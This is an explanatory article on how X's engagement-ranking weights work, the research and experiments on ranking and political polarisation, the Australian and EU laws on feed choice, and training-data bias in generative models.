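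The weights multiply the predicted chance that the viewer will take each action, not the number of people who already have. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as many people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the score falls by 0.0234, which offsets a like probability of about 4.7%. Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all, which is one reason the weights differ, according to comments in the code.

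X then multiplies the total by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts they do. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. None of these multipliers translates directly into reach. The 2023 code raised paying subscribers' scores two- to fourfold, but Narayanan warned that the gain in audience could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the tweet.

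Readers also can't learn much from the weights about which posts do well unless they know the probabilities the weights multiply. X's product chief, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker, but reconstructing someone's feed would require that person's private history and the posts available at the time. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that any bias is now in the trained model and can't be found by reading the code. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that X's servers run it. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

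### How the weights choose between two posts

Suppose post A is a photo of a friend's new puppy and post B is a provocative remark about immigration. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For B, the chances are 2% and 5%.

| Reply weight (like weight 0.5) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 | 0.01 + 1.35 = 1.36 |
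| 5 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 | 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035 |

The model makes the same predictions in every row, and they may all be correct. With a like weight of 0.5, B ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 1, so X wouldn't have changed the order of these two posts by cutting the reply weight from 27 to 13.5, and later to 5.

A separate change might have moved the puppy post above B. The score counts furious and friendly replies equally, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". In a statement that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that in July X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In the published code, the change adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5,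 making it four times as large. If A's author and the user follow each other, A now scores 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25. If B comes from a stranger, it scores 0.26 × 0.75 = 0.195 and drops below the puppy post. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but offered no data.

### Why people engage with posts they don't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins its explanation with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it out of reach. A host who goes by behaviour alone will refill it in either case.

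Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. One is impulsive and moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The other thinks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and regains control only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. For an average visit, the basic version of the model implies

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

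Here q is the chance that the user still wants more after each post, and p is the chance that a post hooks the user's impulsive self. A post is worth v while the user wants more and nothing afterwards, and W is the value of whatever else they could do with the time. In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those they viewed after they'd had enough.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

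| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | +1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

As the posts become more compelling, visits get longer and benefit the user less. In the last row, the thoughtful self expects to be worse off after opening the app, so the user quits altogether. A platform that measured only the length of visits would have seen steady progress until then.

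Users can also stay longer because they are benefiting more. If p stays at zero and better posts raise q to 0.95, the user views 20 posts and gains 20. That is twenty times the benefit in the third row from almost the same number of posts, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart by the length of the visit. The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, so its error doesn't come from pursuing advertising money. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help it distinguish the cases. They choose to treat the thoughtful self's wishes as the user's real preferences, but they don't prove that this is the right standard.

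Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose items that matched what they actually wanted than items that matched what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed those items more. But with those items, they also felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

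### An audit of Twitter in 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking served people's stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, the tweet's politics, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

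The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological rankings in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
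| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Readers also felt angrier (+0.27), but slightly happier too (+0.12). They slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but liked its selection of political tweets less.

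GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed the same pattern, so the findings don't depend only on readers being oversensitive. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and each survey covered a single moment. Participants also judged tweets one by one, whereas people on Twitter scroll past many of them. The audit shows which tweets the ranking selected and how people felt immediately after reading them, but it can't establish a lasting change in their attitudes.

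### Values at odds with the feed

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure of what people care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how important they considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model then labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account the user follows would appear in the ranked feed.

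The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the results with each person's own priorities. It is +1 if two lists rank the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. People's own values correlated at +0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values that the ranking amplified. The second correlation is small but precisely estimated (95% interval −0.169 to −0.132). X's ranking tended to promote posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

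| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values amplified, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values that users thought X amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats appeared in both studies, while the figure for Republicans was near zero and changed sign from one study to the other. Users of both parties overestimated how well the ranking suited their values.

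People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, and only Democrats' replies showed the opposite pattern. The table therefore doesn't support the general claim in Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but a large weight can still give them a large share of the total score. If all the other actions were likes and the model predicted each action as often as it happened, replies would supply 66% of the total score with the revised 2023 weights, 42% with the August 2026 weights and 6.8% with equal weights. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that Democrats reply to posts they object to, the model learns that such posts draw replies, and the feed then shows them more of these posts.

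The researchers didn't test this mechanism experimentally, and the evidence for it is thin. The data on participants' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those actions, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them. X hadn't published the weights it was using in autumn 2024, so the researchers used those from 2023.

### Weights, follows or posts

Who people follow can't explain the main findings by itself. Epstein's team examined only posts from followed accounts, and those posts matched users' values reasonably well before X ranked them. Milli's team also compared the ranked feed with what participants' own follows would have produced. But over the years, the ranking influences who people follow, because their feeds show them new accounts. Both comparisons therefore miss some of the ranking's effect.

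The supply of posts is harder to rule out. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model trained on that engagement could favour such posts for everyone, including Democrats who never reply to anything. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap between the parties might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from a difference in how readily people respond to posts they disagree with. (People who post also adapt to whatever the ranking rewards.)

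A study published months before Musk bought Twitter gives some support to explanations that don't depend on the current owner or the recent weights. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they examined. In the United States, it favoured right-leaning news sources. Contrary to a common belief, they found no evidence that it amplified the far left and far right more than moderates.

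Some people suspect deliberate favouritism instead. The 2023 code contained labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Wiedemann takes these as a sign of preferences for Musk's posts and of measurements favouring Republicans. Messing interprets them as statistics for checking how new features affected prominent accounts and, with the party labels, whether they affected both sides equally. If he is right, the labels didn't raise anyone's score, although engineers who track a number may well try to improve it.

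The arithmetic and Bier's admission about the reply predictor make it likely that heavy reply weights promoted angry posts, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the weights or why it differed between the parties. Finding out would require changing only the weights while keeping the users, posts and predictions the same. The August release provides the weights for such a test, but not access to live users.

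### Amplified compared with what

A feed amplifies a topic when it shows it more often than a baseline feed would, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose 30% of the posts in someone's ranked feed are political, compared with 20% in a chronological feed of accounts they follow, 40% among all posts on the platform, and 15% among the posts they say they want. The ranking increases the share of political posts by half relative to the chronological feed and doubles it relative to what the user says they want, but reduces it by a quarter relative to the whole platform.

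Researchers usually choose the chronological feed as their baseline. In the 2023 preprint of their audit, Milli and colleagues explain that Twitter offered it as an alternative to the ranked feed, which makes it a realistic comparison. It isn't neutral, because people who post more often take up more of it. The two feeds also draw on different pools of posts. According to Messing, for a person who follows many accounts, only about half of the candidates for the 2023 ranked feed came from those accounts. Milli's comparison therefore combines the effect of ranking posts with the effect of adding strangers' posts. Epstein's comparison isolates the effect of ranking followed accounts' posts, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding others.

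Different baselines and measures can give results that seem to conflict. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with the tweets of accounts they followed, and classified the accounts by political leaning. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% interval 5.0% to 42.6%). A feed can favour political allies in this way and still show Democrats posts they object to, because an account can share a user's politics while its most prominent posts express anger or a demand for order that clashes with the user's values.

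### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is the wrong target, feeds could instead rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ratings they had already collected. For each participant, they took the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness.

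Most of that improvement, however, came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own party but about as many on the opposing party. When the researchers broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and the reader's own side gained no extra space. The problem may have been exaggerated because the feed drew on only twenty tweets, about half of them selected for engagement, which left few polite tweets by opponents to choose from.

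A platform could instead ask people about their values once and apply the answers to every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's own X feeds by the values they considered important, then asked them to identify the re-ranked feed when neither feed was labelled. People could tell it from X's ranking, but less easily when they had combined several values in more complicated ways. People may recognise a feed without preferring it, and Epstein told 404 Media that value-based ranking could create echo chambers.

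Survey answers have weaknesses too. As Milli and colleagues note, economists often trust people's choices more than their answers, which may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Answers are also scarce, whereas every visit produces engagement data. Many platforms therefore train models to predict survey answers and add those predictions to the ranking score, though engagement still dominates it. Eighteen specialists from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that survey-based ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. A company might then lose some clicks today but keep the user, as the crisps model also predicts for anyone close to quitting.

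## Experiments with different feed rankings

Simulations can show which posts a different ranking would select, but not how people would think or behave after weeks of seeing them. To find out, researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of real users. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 points. Users don't necessarily prefer a feed that narrows this gap.

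### Switching the ranking off and on

Critics of engagement ranking often propose returning to a chronological feed of followed accounts. Academics working with Meta tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the trial saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but showed no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists similar null results from Meta trials that limited reshared posts, ranked like-minded sources lower or removed political adverts.

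Gauthier and colleagues object that switching a ranking off may have no effect even if switching it on did, because the effects of earlier use may last. In 2023, they tested both changes on X, where users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They compared people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

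The table gives the effects in standard deviations. In the political rows, positive numbers mean a shift toward conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
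| All policy and news questions combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | +0.002 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. The second comparison covered about three times as many people as the first and could have detected a reversal of the same size, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects.

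If answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would make the average person who switched the ranking on more conservative than about 55% of those who kept the chronological feed. Answers to individual questions differed by a few percentage points. For example, 25.2% of those who switched the ranking on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

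People's views of policies and current events changed, but their feelings about the parties did not. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are harder to change in a few weeks. The views of Republicans and independents seem to have changed, while those of Democrats changed little, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Why switching back may not undo the effect

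The researchers' explanation is that the ranking changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after the ranking is switched off. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3% in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. Among participants who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

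Suppose Maya follows 40 accounts, none of them political, and the ranked feed leads her to follow 10 activists. If all 50 accounts post equally often, a fifth of the posts in her chronological feed will come from activists, compared with none if she had never used the ranked feed. An experiment that only switches her ranking off does not measure that difference.

Gauthier and colleagues looked for this pattern in the chronological feeds of both groups in the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched the ranking on than in the feeds of those who hadn't. The two groups' feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment.

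Other experiments fit the explanation. Leaving a platform also removes the posts of followed accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In a 2020 study, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with views opposed to their own. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 0.96 points, which suggests that changing subscriptions can have a small effect.

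But the X experiment doesn't prove that new follows caused the change in opinions or made it last. The researchers randomised which feed people used, not whom they followed, and they didn't switch anyone's ranking on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had kept the default, for instance in how much they want to control what they see. The difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match in characteristics like age and education, but they had no data on traits like a desire for control.

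The study also has less data on the mechanism than on attitudes. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 people and recordings of feeds at the end of the experiment for only 599. They relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results are from X in the summer of 2023, so they may not apply to Facebook, or to X after later changes to its ranking.

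### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including the accounts, topics and age of the posts. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on 1,256 X users. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed, so that some participants saw more of them and others saw fewer. Participants who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

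Because the effect went both ways, it is harder to attribute to people noticing that their feed had changed. It also shows that a ranking can quickly change feelings about the parties, even though seven weeks on a different tab did not in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that a chronological feed still contains hostile posts from followed accounts, so changing tabs reduces them less directly.

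### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of rankings over a longer period. Their study, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose two rankings themselves and selected three through a competition judged by experts. They assigned each participant to one of these five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

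A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts from the platform and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts, and in some cases removed or added some, before the user saw the feed. The extension also sent the control group's posts through the server but left their feed unchanged, so that a slower feed couldn't explain the results.

| Ranking | Change to the feed |
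|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves posts and comments up if Google's Perspective software gives them high scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, but also moves posts and comments down for qualities such as insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California |
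| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to value |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The first two rankings can order the same posts differently. The second one's weights follow the formula

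score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "bridging" is the average of the positive qualities, and the other two terms cover manipulative rhetoric and abuse. Suppose a moving account of a family's eviction blames the other party for it. It scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a mild post about a local library scores 0.4, 0 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the eviction first, at 0.6 to 0.4. With the penalties, the eviction post scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 and falls below the library.

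Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The index combines the warmth ratings with questions about having friends in each party. On the warmth ratings alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. "Add News" (−0.044) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042) had statistically significant effects on the index. The estimates for the other three rankings were also negative, and the study was too small to establish which ranking worked best.

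Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, support for political violence or empathy with the other party. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even with Add News, which was designed to improve it.

Participants with new rankings spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. One ranking, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it doesn't know why the platforms differed. The extension measured only desktop use, so the figures don't show whether phone use changed.

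The increase on X is evidence against the argument that a platform must lose its audience if it makes its feed less divisive. X's own ranking evidently didn't maximise the time these people spent on its website. X wouldn't necessarily earn more by adopting one of the alternatives, since its revenue also depends on things like which adverts people see and click.

People also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether, on each platform, participants had recently had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index combining their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), while the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking had no significant effect. Bad news and posts that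 contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and Challenging Stereotypes may also have removed posts that users valued.

### Whether so small an effect matters

For one person, a change of 0.027 standard deviations is negligible. If scores followed a bell curve, the average participant with a new ranking would be less polarised than about 51% of the control group, instead of 50%. The result may also be due to chance. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests of rankings that did nothing would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. However, four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarisation, and all five estimates were in the expected direction.

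Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change with the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which has been about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. By that comparison, the rankings reversed about two and a half years of that increase. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because a rise of 0.6 points in a year is also hard to notice.

A better argument is that a platform could apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it in place. One-off measures, such as watching an advert or talking to someone from the other party, reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect wears off. The new rankings still had an effect in surveys over several months, although people had used them for less time than the study's six months. Some didn't start on Facebook until late October, less than three months before the final survey in January.

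The blog post also gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of the rankings. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, so participants still saw the platforms' usual rankings there. Less polarised users might share fewer divisive posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if the ranking rewarded different posts. The last two reasons are predictions about what would happen if everyone's feed changed, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't test.

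Researchers also disagree about how much affective polarisation matters. Stray and colleagues link it to political intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence of a connection with anti-democratic attitudes or violence. Their trial reduced polarisation without significantly changing support for violence. If a change of 0.027 standard deviations in polarisation is important, the decline of 0.038 in users' experiences deserves some weight too. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks the most promising of the five because it was one of the two with a clear effect on polarisation and didn't measurably worsen people's experiences.

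### Users' own approval or approval from both sides

Ranking by stated preference uses what each user says they want, whereas bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups that usually disagree. X uses bridging in Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

Diverse Approval was the most direct test of bridging in the Challenge. A language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Democrat and an average Republican, on a scale from 1 to 5. The post's bridging score was

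bridging score = the lower of the Democratic and Republican scores

and the ranking added only posts that scored at least 3.

| Post | Democrat | Republican | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Report on a flood rescue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A feed based on a typical Democrat's stated wishes would put the attack post first. Ranking by the average would treat the two posts as equal, since strong approval from one side offsets dislike from the other. The bridging score doesn't allow this offsetting, so only the flood rescue post is eligible.

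The obvious drawback is that a post can score poorly because it matters a great deal to one group but doesn't interest another. This might happen to a report about discrimination against a minority, even if it is accurate and the people it concerns very much want to see it. Choosing the groups is also a political decision, and a score based on the two main parties doesn't reflect disagreements between, say, tenants and landlords.

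The evidence for Diverse Approval is weak as well. Its effect on polarisation wasn't statistically significant, and the team didn't systematically check the language model's scores against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans. It's therefore unclear whether bridging itself has little effect or the model was bad at recognising posts that both sides value.

Ranking by stated preference faces the opposite objection, that users may see only what they agree with. The simulation by Milli and colleagues supports this, but they didn't test the resulting feed on people over several weeks, so its effect on attitudes is unknown. The results for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes suggest a real conflict between satisfying users and broadening what they see, because people reported worse experiences when the feed included more news or more challenges to their assumptions. A platform that aimed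 only to satisfy users would have had a reason to drop both, even though Add News reduced polarisation.

User controls let people, for example, choose a chronological feed, mute a topic or pick one of several rankings. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that would let users of Bluesky, a rival to X, choose or create customised feeds. People who dislike political hostility would probably be the first to choose a feed that reduces it, so voluntary controls may have little effect on people who enjoy it.

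Showing people posts from the accounts they chose can also narrow what they see. In the X experiment, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds but only 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share fell only slightly, from 54.2% to 52.4%. Democrats therefore saw a smaller share of opposing views in the chronological feed, while Republicans did not.

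It's less clear that people become more hostile when they see more posts they agree with. When academics working with Meta ranked like-minded sources lower, they found no effect on polarisation. The trial by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that the tone of political posts matters, and a feed can show fewer insults without removing every post by the other side.

### Feed choice in law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things like someone's interests or behaviour. The version without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could instead show the posts that are most popular across all users, which would still favour whatever draws the most engagement.

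Australia has gone further by applying the choice to the default feed. *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) sets out the government's September 2026 plan to require social media platforms to notify new and existing users that they can choose between personalised recommendations and a feed of the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from having social media accounts.

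Parliament passed the underlying law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the law lets the communications minister specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. The government has announced a 12-month transition, so platforms don't have to provide the new default yet. The maximum penalty for breaching the law's wider duty to prevent serious harm is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

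The default matters because a platform can offer a "Following" tab and still return users to recommendations every time they open the app. Three-quarters of participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, though some may have preferred it. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts thought it would be better to leave recommendations off unless the user asked for them.

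*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the Australian plan as a move to chronological defaults. But the government's announcement specifies only which accounts supply the posts. As GeekRadar points out, it leaves their order open. Platforms might therefore be able to keep ranking those posts by engagement unless the minister's rules forbid it. This could preserve much of the problem, because Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking clashed with users' values even among posts from accounts they followed.

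Hutchinson also reports that Meta and other platforms often object that users say they prefer feeds without algorithms but always engage less with them. The X experiment partly supports this, since people used X more when they switched the ranking on. Greater use isn't evidence that they were better off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on their well-being.

The law's wider duty of care may not cover the political effects that these experiments measure. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the September draft (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft's narrow idea of a safe online environment would be unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections. Such risks are central to the EU's law. The Australian opposition objects that even the narrower duty goes too far. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that opposition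 leader Angus Taylor called the bill a blank cheque for political censorship and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, someone who opts out of the ranked feed after years of using it will still see posts from accounts it led them to follow. The choice of feed could make more difference to new users, who haven't yet decided whom to follow, but the X experiment didn't include any.

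## Bias from the training data of generative models

Generative models learn mostly from text and pictures that people made for other purposes, whereas recommenders learn from what their users do. A collection of such material, called a corpus, can be faulty in four ways. It can contain little by or about some groups. It can mention a group mostly in stereotyped contexts. The developer's filters can delete one group's text more often than another's. Labels and captions can reflect the judgements of the people who wrote them. All four faults reach the output through training, when a text model learns to predict the next token and an image generator learns to predict the noise added to a captioned picture.

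### Groups and languages with little material

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, one of the first detailed audits of a web corpus, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 language model. They looked up where 175,000 of the pages in C4 were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to authorship, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia.

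Dodge and colleagues also used software to classify the documents by variety of English. It assigned 97.8% to the variety associated with white Americans, 0.09% to the one associated with Hispanic Americans and 0.07% to African American English. The software classifies text by its wording and was trained on tweets, so it would usually assign a page in standard English by a Black author to the variety associated with white Americans.

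Training minimises the average error over the whole corpus, which gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the text. Suppose an adjustment to a model lowers the loss by 0.001 per token on white-aligned pages and raises it by 1, a large deterioration, on pages in African American English. If all pages are equally long, the average loss changes by

−(0.978 × 0.001) + (0.0007 × 1) ≈ −0.0003

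Training favours the adjustment because it improves the total. A model with enough capacity may avoid this trade-off, but it still has few examples of the dialect to learn from.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a test of two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with prompts in ten varieties of English. Native speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in the answers to minority dialects. A scarcity of training data in a dialect could explain why a chatbot misunderstands it. Scarcity explains condescension less well, since a model more likely learns that from the way people write to or about the dialect's speakers.

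Image collections are unbalanced too. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analysed 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images that many image generators have learned from. One face-analysis program classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another classified more than 70% as male. Both classified 50% to 60% as white. Women were over-represented among the young faces and men among the older ones. The racial shares are approximate because one of the programs correctly classifies 94% of white faces but only 75% of other faces in its own benchmark.

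### Stereotypes in the surrounding words

A group can appear often in a corpus and still appear mostly in one role. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 90% of cases and "he" in 10%, the average loss for a model that gives "she" a probability p is

−0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.9. A well-trained model therefore reproduces the proportion in the text, whatever produced it.

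Researchers first measured this systematically in word embeddings. The numbers for each word summarise the words that appear near it, so words used in similar company get similar numbers. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their version replaces reaction time with cosine similarity:

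association of a word = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

effect size = (average association of flowers − average association of insects) / standard deviation of all the associations

Suppose the associations are 0.09 for "rose", 0.05 for "lily", 0.03 for "bee" and −0.05 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.07 and the insects −0.01, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.051, so the effect size is 0.08 / 0.051, or about 1.6. The maximum effect size is 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

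In embeddings trained on web text, the effect size was 1.50 for flowers compared with insects, and 1.41 for names common among white Americans compared with names common among Black Americans. People tested with similar words had shown effects of 1.35 and 1.17, but the human and embedding figures aren't comparable, because the human test measures variation between people and the embedding test measures variation between words.

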